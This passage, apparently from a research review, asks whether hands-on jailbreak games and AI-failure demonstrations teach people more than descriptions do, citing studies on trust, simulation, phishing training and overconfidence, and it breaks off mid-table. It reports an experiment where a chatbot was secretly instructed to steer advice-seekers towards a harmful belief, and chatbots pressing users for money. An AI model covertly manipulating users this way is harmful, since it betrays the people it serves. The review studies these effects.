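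Sixteen people followed the flattering chatbot throughout without learning the correct answers, yet 15 of them called its responses unreliable or inaccurate. Many participants also blamed the customised version. Of those who used the flattering chatbot, 38% said they would keep using language models under different conditions, such as with standard ChatGPT. People can therefore treat a badly behaved chatbot as an exception, especially when they know someone has customised it.

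Outside the laboratory, a chatbot's benefits can outweigh its errors. Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 ChatGPT users and interviewed 12 of them for *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*. Users became more cautious after meeting false information but trusted ChatGPT more when they saw advantages in using it. Tolsdorf and colleagues similarly found that trust rose among people who probed a useful chatbot.

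### Algorithm aversion

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake, and avoided the algorithm even after watching it outperform the human. They called this algorithm aversion. A fall in trust after an error may be justified, so to show aversion, researchers also have to compare trust in the AI with trust in a human or with the AI's own record. *When Should I Trust This?* likens its results to algorithm aversion, but its participants never rated a human adviser.

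Other research has found the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in which people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that human projection could explain both, because people who see an AI system solve a hard problem will expect too much of it, and people who see it fail an easy one will expect too little.

People can also keep relying on a system after it fails badly. Freel and colleagues cite an older study in which people kept relying on an automated engine monitor after it failed in a simulated catastrophe. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 people judged a technician who worked with AI support. When the technician performed badly, people trusted the technician less, but their trust in the AI did not change significantly. They seem to have blamed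 the technician, who gave them the information.

How people respond to seeing an AI fail probably depends on how strange the failure looks, how useful the system has been and whom they hold responsible. The evidence does not support a general rule that they abandon AI afterwards. In a jailbreak, players could attribute the failure to the model, the company or their own skill, and researchers could find out which by asking them.

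### A chatbot with a hidden agenda

Smith, Eslami and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles a jailbreak demonstration in some ways (*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 2026). They secretly instructed a chatbot to steer users towards a harmful belief, and 488 people asked it for advice on a topic such as money or overwork. After the chatbot's third reply, 238 participants began to see warnings from DISARM, a tool that labelled manipulative replies and explained the tactics. The other 250 saw no warnings.

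The warnings worked well in the short term. People who were warned moved 3.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for those who weren't. The researchers then told both groups about the manipulation and asked again about AI assistants in general. The table shows average agreement on a seven-point scale before the conversation and after this explanation.

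| Statement about AI assistants in general | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| They give useful, competent advice | 5.26 → 5.04 | 5.22 → 4.84 |
| They have users' best interests in mind | 4.60 → 4.54 | 4.61 → 4.18 |
| They are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 → 4.52 | 4.83 → 4.26 |
| I would act on their advice without double-checking | 3.29 → 2.99 | 3.47 → 3.07 |

The average fell on every statement. The drop was statistically significant on all but one, where the average went from 4.60 to 4.54, and that was also the only statement on which the drop differed significantly between the groups. No group talked to an ordinary chatbot, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the manipulation from the effects of answering the same questions twice or hearing about manipulation from researchers.

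As in many jailbreak demonstrations, an organiser arranged for one chatbot to misbehave and then explained what had happened, and participants changed their opinion of AI in general. But these participants had asked for advice and the chatbot had worked against them, whereas players of an attack game know that they are causing the failure. The researchers had also written the chatbot's instructions, so its behaviour did not show that anyone could overcome its safeguards.

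This experience was more relevant to ordinary use than most jailbreaks are. A company could give its chatbot a hidden agenda, and a customer asking for advice might never find out. So it was reasonable for participants to become less sure that AI assistants are honest about their aims, which was the belief that fell most in both groups. They had less reason to doubt the competence of AI assistants in general, because a chatbot that misleads people on instruction is little evidence of how well others answer when they are trying to help. Participants did distinguish between the two, since their belief in competence fell less than their belief in honesty. To find out whether they had become better at spotting bad advice or merely more suspicious, researchers would need to show them good and bad advice and count how often they rejected each.

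## Whether taking part teaches more than reading or watching

An organiser who wants people to understand how AI fails could show them a film of somebody else's jailbreak or a page of measured failure rates, which would be cheaper than letting them attack a chatbot themselves. None of the studies of people attacking or probing chatbots compared them with people who watched or read about the same failures, so it is unclear how much the attacking itself contributed. Researchers have made such comparisons for drugs, vaccines and investments, and two recent experiments looked at how people learn about AI.

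Taking part usually combines agency (people choose what to try), feedback (they find out what happened) and vividness (they see the failure happen). Some exercises also show failures as often as they really occur, which attack games do not. Researchers can tell which of these factors matters only by comparing groups that differ in just one, and few design their trials that way.

### Drawing outcomes at their true rates

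Simulated experience lets people draw outcomes one by one from a display that shows them at their true frequencies. It works like the button task in the gamble experiments, except that a computer can run hundreds of draws quickly, so people also see the rare outcomes.

It should help most with problems that are hard to work out from a description. Suppose one chatbot answer in 100 is seriously wrong, and a warning light comes on for 90% of the wrong answers but also for 9% of the right ones. When the light is on, the chance that the answer is wrong is

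P(wrong, given a warning) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 9%

Someone who can't do this calculation could watch 1,000 answers and count. The light would come on for about 98 of them, and about nine of those 98 would be wrong.

In *Experiencing Simulated Outcomes*, Soyer and Hogarth (2015) had people answer seven well-known probability problems with and without simulated outcomes. After the simulation, even people with little grasp of statistics answered accurately, and many preferred learning this way. The same happened in a second experiment, where participants interpreted a statistical analysis to make investment decisions.

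In *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, Hogarth and Soyer (2011) compare "kind" experience, which does not mislead, with a description that people find hard to understand. A description such as "wrong once in 200 answers" is already fairly clear, so a simulation would presumably add less to it. In *Communicating forecasts* (2015), they add that people estimate frequencies well when feedback is plentiful and unbiased.

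### A head start for investors

In *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays* (2013), Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley compared four ways of explaining an investment's risk: numbers, a graph, drawing sample returns, and a "risk tool" that combined them. In *Do Risk Simulations Lead to Persistently Better Investment Decisions?* (2016), Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger wrote that people who used such simulations accepted more risk and did not regret it afterwards. They then tested whether the effect lasts.

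In one experiment, 551 people in Germany had to divide money between a safe account paying 1.8% a year and a risky fund that returned 7% a year on average. One group read the figures and saw a bar chart. Two other groups also saw 50 possible results after seven years. They drew at least 15 of these results themselves by clicking. One of these two groups also saw how the investment rose and fell during those years.

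The readers put 43.8% of their money into the risky fund, while the two simulation groups put in 51.6% and 49.8%. People in the simulation groups felt better informed (3.72 and 3.89 on a six-point scale, against 3.45 for the readers) but no more confident that they had chosen well. Bradbury and colleagues point out that taking more risk doesn't mean understanding it, and the same is true of feeling informed.

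Including that first choice, participants made 14 decisions, one a day, as the imaginary investment advanced in half-year steps. They saw how their money had done and could move it. With this regular feedback, the readers gradually took more risk until they roughly matched the simulation groups, which led Bradbury and colleagues to describe simulation as a substitute for real investment experience. The simulations had no detectable effect on how much people traded or how they reacted to gains and losses.

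Chatbot users are less able than investors to catch up, because they don't get a daily count of the wrong answers they accepted. A simulation could therefore be more useful for them than for investors, although this study cannot show that.

### Four trials on opioids

The most thorough comparisons of simulation with description come from a German project on strong opioids, which doctors often prescribe for long-term pain despite little evidence that they help. Odette Wegwarth and her colleagues ran four randomised trials of 300 people each. *The Role of Simulated-Experience and Descriptive Formats on Perceiving Risks* (2022) covers patients, *Educating physicians on strong opioids by descriptive versus simulated-experience formats* (2022) covers general practitioners (GPs) and pain specialists, and *Educating Pharmacists on the Risks of Strong Opioids* (2021) covers pharmacists.

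Half of each group received a "fact box", a table of how many patients in 100 benefit from the drugs and how many suffer each kind of harm. The other half received a simulation that showed the same information unfolding over 12 months of treatment. Everyone estimated six of the figures before and immediately after seeing the information. Nine months later, the researchers asked those they could still reach what they had done since.

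| Participants | Accuracy straight afterwards | Reported behaviour nine months later |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Fact box better: 59.4% of estimates correct, against 52.7% with the simulation | 57% had cut down or stopped after the simulation, 41% after the fact box |
| GPs | No clear difference | Strong-opioid prescribing 1.9 percentage points lower after the simulation |
| Pain specialists | Fact box better on one estimate of six | Strong-opioid prescribing 2.0 points lower after the simulation |
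| Pharmacists | Fact box better on two estimates of six | No difference between the groups in the advice they gave |

No group learned the figures better from the simulation than from the fact box, and patients and pharmacists learned them slightly worse. Patients nevertheless seem to have acted on the simulation more. Straight after the lesson, similar shares of patients wanted to change their treatment (51.3% with the fact box and 54.7% with the simulation), so the difference arose later, in whether they did what they had intended.

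That evidence has weaknesses. All the behaviour is self-reported, and by the follow-up the trials had lost about a fifth of the patients and nearly 30% of the doctors. Wegwarth and colleagues conclude that the simulation changed the pharmacists' advice more, because the simulation group showed more statistically significant changes from its own starting point. But a direct comparison of the two groups, which the random assignment was meant to allow, found no difference.

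In these trials, the simulation took less active participation than the fact box. People had to move the mouse over each cell of the fact box to reveal its number, while the simulation ran after one click on "play". It had optional controls for replaying it or picking out one outcome, but only 15 of the 150 patients used them. Wegwarth and colleagues suggest that simulations may have done better in earlier research partly because they required more activity than the descriptions did.

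So agency cannot explain why patients who saw the simulation changed their behaviour more. The researchers guess that this happened because the simulation showed the benefits arriving early and the harms building up over time, whereas the fact box showed a single point in time.

Many doctors did not learn the figures from either format. Immediately after seeing how many patients in 100 get substantial pain relief, only 8.7% of GPs who saw the fact box and 4.7% of those who used the simulation gave an estimate within 15% of the right number. Wegwarth and colleagues suspect the GPs were exhausted and short of time, because the trial took place in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. The audience at a jailbreak demonstration may likewise not learn an error rate shown on a slide.

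### Hesitant about a vaccine

The same group later compared an interactive simulation with ordinary text in *Vaccination Intention Following Receipt of Vaccine Information Through Interactive Simulation vs Text* (Wegwarth, Mansmann and colleagues, 2023). They recruited 1,255 unvaccinated adults in Germany who were undecided about the COVID-19 vaccine. Both formats gave the risks of infection, hospital treatment and death per 100,000 people with and without vaccination, along with the vaccine's possible side effects.

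After the simulation, 32.6% of participants took a more favourable view of the balance of benefits and harms, compared with 18.0% after the text. The effect on intentions was much smaller. After the simulation, 19.5% became more willing to be vaccinated and 9.7% became less willing, compared with 15.3% and 10.8% after the text.

By chance, 55.0% of the simulation group started out believing that the harms outweighed the benefits, against 47.8% of the text group. The simulation group therefore had more room to become positive, although Wegwarth and colleagues adjusted for this and argue that sceptical participants should have been harder to persuade. The study ended right after the lesson and did not test whether participants remembered the figures. It shows that opinions moved further after the simulation, but not that they became more accurate or that anyone got vaccinated as a result.

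### Playing the part of a language model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* reports a trial in which 141 people in the US used LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which they played a language model in training. They predicted the next word of a text, imitated sample answers, and then picked which of two replies would earn the higher reward. The other 133 participants watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

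On a seven-point scale, trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70 in the hands-on group and from 4.91 to 4.54 in the video group. Each drop was statistically significant, but the difference between them was not. The researchers suggest that both lessons lowered trust because both discussed AI's limitations. A study that measured only trust would have found no advantage for the hands-on tutorial over the video.

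Next, each participant talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money from them for no particular cause, or steered them towards certain hotels. The LLMimic group had 42% lower odds of complying (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96).

The share of people who agree falls proportionally less than the odds do. In the video group, 32.4% of the people the chatbot asked for money without a cause agreed to pay. If the overall odds ratio applied to that task, the share in the LLMimic group would be about 22%, or roughly a third lower. The confidence interval is wide enough to include a very small effect, and participants knew that no real money was involved.

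Trust and reliance changed differently in this result. Ratings of trust fell about equally across groups, but the hands-on group gave in less often. That group also rated its own knowledge of AI higher, but neither that rating nor trust explained who resisted. If the effect is real, something else about the tutorial must have caused it.

The protection may have come from LLMimic's content rather than its role-play. LLMimic contained examples of manipulation and showed how a model uses emotional appeals and personal details to persuade, while the video covered the history of AI. Only the LLMimic group had therefore been taught about the kind of persuasion they were about to face, and a film or leaflet with the same content might have protected them equally well. The researchers acknowledge that a more closely matched comparison is needed to separate the effects of content and design.

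The LLMimic group was persuaded less often by the charity and hotel chatbots as well as by the one trying to extract money, which suggests a general resistance to AI persuasion. Games that teach people to spot misinformation raise the same worry. There are also hints of better judgement. Among people who paid, the LLMimic group gave more on average to the charity than the video group did ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot that asked for money without a cause ($43.18 against $60.82). But these averages exclude everyone who refused to pay, and the tutorial may have changed who refused.

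### Learning when to believe an overconfident AI

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, rewarded 200 people for predicting when an AI would fail, whereas an attack game rewards people for making it fail. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw a cloud of moving dots for one second, then the AI's answer to which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the answer was right and found out immediately. The colours were in fact equally common, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

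The AI was right half the time, but each of four groups saw a version whose confidence meant something different. In the overconfident version, the best strategy was to believe the AI only when it reported more than about 75% confidence. In the reversed version, high confidence meant the answer was probably wrong.

| The AI's confidence was | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
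|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, these participants got better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than just becoming more suspicious. The share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 62% to 19%, and by the end they were accepting 92% of the right ones. Few studies of AI demonstrations measure this ability.

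Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that separates a general leaning towards trust from attention to the AI's signals:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *c* is the confidence the AI reports, *v* is the participant's estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, *b* is baseline trust, and *w* is how strongly the participant responds to differences in confidence. After each round, *b* and *w* shift in proportion to how wrong the participant's estimate was.

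When the AI reports 50% confidence, the last term is zero and only *b* matters. In the overconfident group, the average *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9, which means that participants began by treating a reported 50% as about 65% and ended by treating it as about 13%. The true figure was close to zero, so their estimate had improved a lot but was still too high. Their baseline trust fell, but *w* rose several times over, which means that they paid more attention to the AI's confidence than before.

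Feedback did not help everyone. In the reversed group, 44% still got no more than 60% of their judgements right in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. People readily learned to discount the AI's confidence, but many did not learn that higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong.

No group in this experiment read a description instead of taking part. Participants might have learned in seconds, from a sentence such as "only believe this AI when it is more than 75% confident", what took them 50 rounds to learn by practice. Short written accounts of an AI system's weaknesses helped people in the bird-identification experiment. The conditions were also unusually favourable, since every answer came with a useful confidence score and immediate feedback. Li and Steyvers did not test whether the skill lasted beyond the session or carried over to another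 system.

### Falling for a fake phishing email

Simulated phishing is probably the closest large-scale parallel to the jailbreak workshop. An employer sends its staff fake scam emails, and anyone who clicks the link immediately gets a short lesson. If people need to fail personally and get immediate feedback in order to learn, this method should work well.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month randomised trial of phishing training with more than 19,500 employees of a US hospital system, who received ten rounds of fake phishing emails. Training lowered the rate at which employees fell for the emails by less than two percentage points. Most employees spent very little time on the lessons. Those who completed interactive lessons fell for fewer later emails, but completion was voluntary, so they may already have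 been more careful.

An earlier study, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022), followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. It found that this kind of training did not make them more resistant to phishing and may have made them more vulnerable.

Training people outside their inbox can work better for a while. Reinheimer and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Phishing Awareness and Education over Time*, tested employees of a German public authority after a course. The employees were still better at telling phishing from genuine emails after four months than before the course, but not after six.

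People who sign up for a jailbreak workshop will be more attentive than an employee who clicked a link between meetings, so the hospital result may understate how much a workshop teaches. But the hospital trial measured what people did on an ordinary working day, when they were not expecting a test. Most research on AI demonstrations measures what people say a few minutes after the session, when any effect is likely to be largest.

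### Which ingredient does the work

The evidence for improving discrimination is strongest for feedback, because Li and Steyvers' participants had nothing else to learn from. But the feedback has to be on the judgement that people will later need to make. Employees who click a fake email learn that they were wrong about that email, but they get far less practice at telling good from bad than someone who judges 50 answers in a row.

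The phishing trials are also evidence against relying on vividness alone, since falling for a trick is a very vivid lesson. Hertwig and Wulff note that people's own experience immediately feels authoritative to them. That could help explain why patients acted on a simulation even though they remembered its figures less well, but it would also make a misleading experience as persuasive as an accurate one.

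Nobody has isolated the effects of agency or representative frequencies in these trials. To test agency, researchers could record one person's session and show it to another, so that both see the same outcomes but only one makes the choices. To test frequencies, they could give two groups the same simulation, with failures at the true rate for one group and ten times that rate for the other. Until someone does, the case for using true frequencies rests mainly on the fact that people remember fairly accurately how often they saw something happen, so to judge its rate correctly they need to have seen it about as often as it really happens.

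An attack game gives players agency, vividness and fast feedback, but the feedback shows whether their attack worked. Someone who uses a chatbot for work needs practice deciding whether to believe its answers, and can play for hours without having to do that.

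## Overconfidence after hands-on practice

Playing an attack game can make people overconfident about the chatbot or about themselves. Players whose attacks all fail may conclude that the system is safe, while those who beat several levels may think they understand it too well to be misled by it.

Someone who overrates a chatbot will probably check its answers too seldom, while someone who overrates themselves may reject good advice. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, describes an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to rely on AI too little. Koch also cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those who trusted AI more put less critical thought into using it, but those who were more confident in their own abilities examined its output more actively. So people's confidence that a chatbot won't fool them is mainly a problem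 if they stop checking its answers.

### What failed attacks rule out

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on *p*, statisticians ask how high *p* would have to be for that chance to fall to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation is called the rule of three and works well when *n* is above about 30. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends it for trials in which no patient had a side effect, and warns that finding no side effects does not prove that a treatment is harmless.

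| Failed attempts | Rule of three | Exact 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 20 | 15% | 14% |
| 50 | 6% | 6% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

Twenty failed attempts are therefore compatible with a jailbreak success rate of about one in seven. At that rate, a second player of the same skill would have a 95% chance of breaking the chatbot within 20 attempts. The true rate may well be much lower, but 20 attempts are too few to show it.

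Even this bound is too optimistic for most players because their attempts aren't independent: people tend to reword one idea several times before they try another. If a player tries four ideas five times each, and each idea either always works or never does, the player has in effect made only four attempts. The upper bound on the share of such ideas that work is 53%.

The bound also covers only the kinds of attack the player tried. In FAR.AI's test of Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, so someone who tried 20 random attacks would have had about a 27% chance of finding no universal jailbreak. In the same test, 77% of the experts' attacks were universal jailbreaks.

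The medical guide recommends asking how many patients researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. A player who gets stuck halfway through Gandalf can similarly ask how long and how thoroughly they searched for a way past the level, since many other people have beaten the one that seems unbeatable.

Nobody has measured how often players conclude that a chatbot is safe because they couldn't break it. The nearest evidence is that trust rose among people who probed a chatbot, often without finding the problems they expected.

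### How beginners become overconfident

A little success may be enough to make people overrate themselves. *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018) reports six studies. In four of them, people learned to make uncertain judgements, such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms. According to the paper, participants were not overconfident at first but quickly became so. After a few rounds, they formed enthusiastic but largely mistaken theories about how to do the task. Later rounds gave them evidence against these theories, and their confidence stopped rising for a while.

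Attack games probably encourage theories of this kind. A player who succeeds on the ninth attempt learns that it worked but not why, and may credit a clever phrase even though the same input would have failed a minute later. A 50-minute session, like those at DEF CON, could easily end before the player discovers the mistake. This is a guess, since the zombie diagnosis study did not involve attacks.

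Some of the player's confidence may also be justified, because someone who has beaten seven levels has become better at beating levels. But it would be a mistake to assume that this skill helps with spotting an invented citation or a wrong dose. No researchers have asked players whether they assume this.

### Skid training

Driver education is the clearest parallel, because researchers have measured how short practical courses affect confidence, skill and accidents. Norway trained new drivers in two phases, each with courses on driving in the dark and on slippery roads. Glad (1988), in *Phase 2 in the Driver Education*, found that the first-phase courses had no effect on accident risk. In the second phase, the slippery-road course increased the risk for a couple of years, while the dark-driving course reduced it. Both effects appeared only among men.

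Practical training was therefore not harmful in itself. Perhaps people who drove in the dark mostly learned how little they could see, while those who took the slippery-road course learned a technique they could be proud of. Accident figures alone can't confirm that explanation.

Christensen and Glad (1996) used three methods to study whether a slippery-road course changed the accident risk of heavy-vehicle drivers. Risk was higher after the course by all three methods, but the increase was statistically significant in only one. That method simply compared drivers who had taken the course with drivers who hadn't, and those who had taken it may have driven on icy roads more often.

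Gregersen tested the role of confidence directly in an experiment in Stockholm, published in 1996. He randomly divided 53 learner drivers into two groups and gave each a 30-minute lesson in a car equipped to simulate a slippery road. The "skill" group practised braking and avoiding an obstacle until they were as good at it as possible. The "insight" group learned that their ability to do this in an emergency could be limited and unpredictable. A week later, the skill group rated their own skill higher than the insight group rated theirs, but a driving test found no difference in skill between the groups.

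Greater confidence does not always lead to more accidents. Finland introduced skid training for new drivers in 1990, and researchers compared people who got their licences just before and just after the change. The later group was more confident and less afraid of slippery roads, but the training had no detectable effect on slippery-road accidents.

*How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition?*, a review by the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, concludes that compulsory skid courses in Norway, Sweden and Finland either had no effect on crash risk or increased it. According to SWOV, the courses are too short for complicated and sometimes counterintuitive manoeuvres to become automatic, but drivers think they have mastered them and take more risks.

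A jailbreak workshop is about as short as a skid course, and its participants may be just as pleased with themselves. But a skid course at least tries to teach a skill that drivers need in a skid, while knowing how to jailbreak a chatbot doesn't help someone who asks it about a tax form. A workshop could therefore raise people's confidence without giving them any relevant skill, or participants might see that the tasks differ and become no more confident about tax forms. The driving studies don't show which is more likely.

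### AI literacy and self-assessment

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) tested whether people who know more about AI judge their own performance with it more accurately. Participants worked on 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. In the first study, everyone had to consult ChatGPT at least once per problem. In the second, some people used AI and others didn't, and the researchers promised both groups extra pay for estimating their own scores accurately.

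| Group | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate of own score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT users scored higher but overestimated their scores by nearly four points. In the second study, people who worked alone overestimated by just as much, which suggests that using AI did not cause the overestimation.

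Participants who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, with correlations of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 among ChatGPT users in the second. These account for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation between people. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* quotes researcher Robin Welsch as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". That goes further than the data, which don't show that knowledge caused the overconfidence. The researchers also relied on people's own ratings of their knowledge, and people who exaggerate their knowledge will probably exaggerate their scores too.

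Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, had 973 people judge whether short videos were AI-generated. Participants were right 62% of the time, matching their average prediction, but individual predictions were often far off. The lowest-scoring quarter expected 59% and got 45%, while the highest-scoring quarter expected 64% and got 82%. Participants also overestimated their rank among other people by about 13 percentile points.

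People who rated their AI literacy higher were better at the task but also more overconfident. This is partly circular, because the literacy questionnaire asked about detecting AI, so people were rating much the same ability twice. Still, people can gain confidence faster than they gain skill, and this could happen to a good attack-game player.

An objective test of AI literacy avoids the circularity. For *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026), Zhang, Xiao and colleagues gave 288 Taiwanese teachers both a multiple-choice test and a self-rating questionnaire. The correlations between the two were only 0.07 to 0.24. They then used a statistical model to group teachers with similar answer patterns. Of the 186 who had studied AI literacy before, 75 were in a group that mildly overrated itself, 38 in one that underrated itself, and 73 in one whose self-ratings roughly matched its scores. No overrating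 group appeared among the 102 teachers who had not studied it, but 30 of them rated themselves low and scored low.

A little study may therefore make some people overrate themselves, although Zhang and colleagues emphasise that it is associated with fewer extreme mismatches. Teachers who sought out such courses may also have already differed from those who didn't. The review *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) is more optimistic about AI literacy. It describes users with moderate literacy as having the best-calibrated trust, while novices tend to reject AI and very experienced users may rely on it too much.

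People can also be wrong about how much they rely on AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI for 33% of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. For the easy versions of the tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%. A player may leave a workshop sincerely believing they would never rely on a chatbot for anything important, and later rely on one anyway.

### Teaching people their own limits

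Gregersen's experiment also suggests a remedy, since the drivers who learned about their limits gave lower estimates of their skill and drove just as well. *Training Drivers To Have The Insight to Avoid Emergency Situations* (2017) argues that training in risk awareness and self-awareness can reduce young drivers' crash rates, while courses in emergency manoeuvres can increase them. *Optimism Bias*, a paper on drivers who overrate their skill and safety, describes the evidence on reducing this overconfidence as limited and conflicting, but finds the most promising results in training that uses a difficult situation to show drivers their limits.

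An attack game puts players in a difficult situation, but what they learn depends on how they explain the result. A driver who can't control a skid has good reason to slow down, whether the fault lies with the driver or the car. A player who can't break a chatbot may conclude that they are a poor attacker or that the chatbot is safe. The second conclusion would replace overconfidence in oneself with overconfidence in the system. Whether or not the attack succeeds, the player doesn't learn how often they would believe a wrong answer, which is their most important limitation in ordinary use.

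Participants may also have different goals from the organisers. To try to explain why courses for new drivers had mostly failed, *Conflicting goals of skid training* (1996) compared how much importance instructors and students gave to two course goals, anticipating danger and handling the car. The organiser of an attack game may likewise want players to learn caution, but players score points for technique.

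It is also not enough for people to discover that they can be fooled, since lessons given to employees right after they fell for a simulated phishing email made little difference.

Telling people that someone will check their self-assessments might reduce overconfidence. *Optimism Bias* cites research in which drivers who expected an objective assessment gave lower estimates of their skill and safety. But participants in Fernandes and colleagues' second study expected a reward for accuracy and still overestimated their scores by nearly four points.

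*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports a more promising result. In this experiment, 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in pictures were cancerous. They first practised with the correct answers, then saw the predictions of an AI system that was right 94% of the time, and finally worked alone. One group saw the system's original probabilities, which were cautious given its accuracy. A second group saw more confident probabilities that matched its accuracy, and a third saw only its yes-or-no predictions.

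Only the first group became better calibrated. When this group gave a cell a 90% chance of being cancerous, the researchers' fitted model put the true figure at roughly two-thirds before they saw the AI's predictions and three-quarters afterwards. They had mostly learned to give less extreme answers, and their ability to tell the cells apart did not improve detectably more than the other groups'. The paper cites earlier research in which telling people the correct answer after each judgement did not improve their calibration. Li and Steyvers' participants did learn from such feedback, but they were learning to interpret an AI's confidence, which may be easier than correcting one's own.

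If that earlier research applies to attack games, seeing "success" or "failure" after each attempt won't teach players how confident to be, though seeing a cautious expert's predictions might. Asking players how much they have learned would be a poor test of either method. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy workshop had clearer effects on how students used a language model in a science task than on how they rated themselves, and that their self-ratings did not predict how well they did the task.

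## Blanket distrust and fatalism

An attack game can also leave people too pessimistic about AI, but a fall in trust is sometimes warranted. Someone who expected 2% of a chatbot's tax answers to be wrong and now expects 15% is right to be more pessimistic if the true figure is 15%. Blanket distrust means doubting good answers about as much as bad ones, and fatalism means believing that precautions are pointless. A questionnaire that measures only how much people trust AI could give the same result for warranted pessimism, blanket distrust and fatalism.

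To tell them apart, researchers need the chatbot's measured failure rate and a record of what people do with its answers.

| | Expected failure rate | Answers the person accepts | Precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted pessimism | Moves closer to the measured rate | Fewer bad ones, nearly as many good ones | More checking where failures are likely |
| Blanket distrust | Often overshoots the measured rate | Fewer of both | Checking everything, or giving up the chatbot |
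| Fatalism | May be accurate | About as many of both | Little or no checking |

### Separating suspicion from discernment

Signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, separates discrimination from response bias. Applied to a chatbot, it needs two figures: the share of right answers that a person accepts (*H*) and the share of wrong answers that the person accepts (*F*). Then

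*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. Discrimination, *d′*, is zero for someone who accepts wrong answers as often as right ones. Response bias, *c*, is positive for someone who leans towards rejecting answers and negative for someone who leans towards accepting them.

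Suppose Elif accepts 84% of an AI's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and then attends a jailbreak workshop. The table shows two ways the workshop could change her judgement. The figures in the last column apply if 90 of every 100 answers are right.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | *c* | Correct judgements per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 | 81 |
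| After, with blanket distrust | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 | 53 |
| After, with better discernment | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 84 |

Either way, Elif now catches 84% of the wrong answers instead of 50%. But if she has only become more suspicious, she also rejects half of the right ones.

More suspicion can still be the correct response. The best value of *c* depends on how common wrong answers are and how much harm each kind of mistake does:

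best *c* = (1/*d′*) × ln[(share wrong × cost of accepting a wrong answer) / (share right × cost of rejecting a right answer)]

If 10% of answers are wrong, and accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, someone with a *d′* of 1 does best with a *c* of about −2.2, which means accepting nearly everything. If accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad, the best *c* is 0, and if it is even worse than that, it is better to lean towards distrust. The same person should therefore be far more suspicious of a chatbot's drug doses than of its film recommendations.

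### A game about making fake news

Researchers have applied this method to Bad News, a browser game that teaches people about manipulation by having them practise it, but not yet to attack games. Players run a fake-news business for about 15 minutes, trying to gain followers without losing credibility. They use six techniques, including impersonation, conspiracy theories and trolling. The game's designers, Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, compare this approach, which psychologists call inoculation, to a vaccine, because a weak dose should build resistance to real manipulation.

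Players believed fake headlines less after the game, which researchers initially took as a sign of success. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five studies, four of Bad News and one of a similar game called Go Viral!, to see what had happened to belief in true headlines. They measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which serves the same purpose as *d′* but doesn't assume normal distributions. AUC is the chance that someone rates a random true headline above a random false one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their measure of response bias runs from −1 (believing everything) to 1 (believing nothing).

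The table shows results from three of the studies. In two of them, a control group played Tetris. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Game and year of study | People | Discrimination, before → after | Response bias, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
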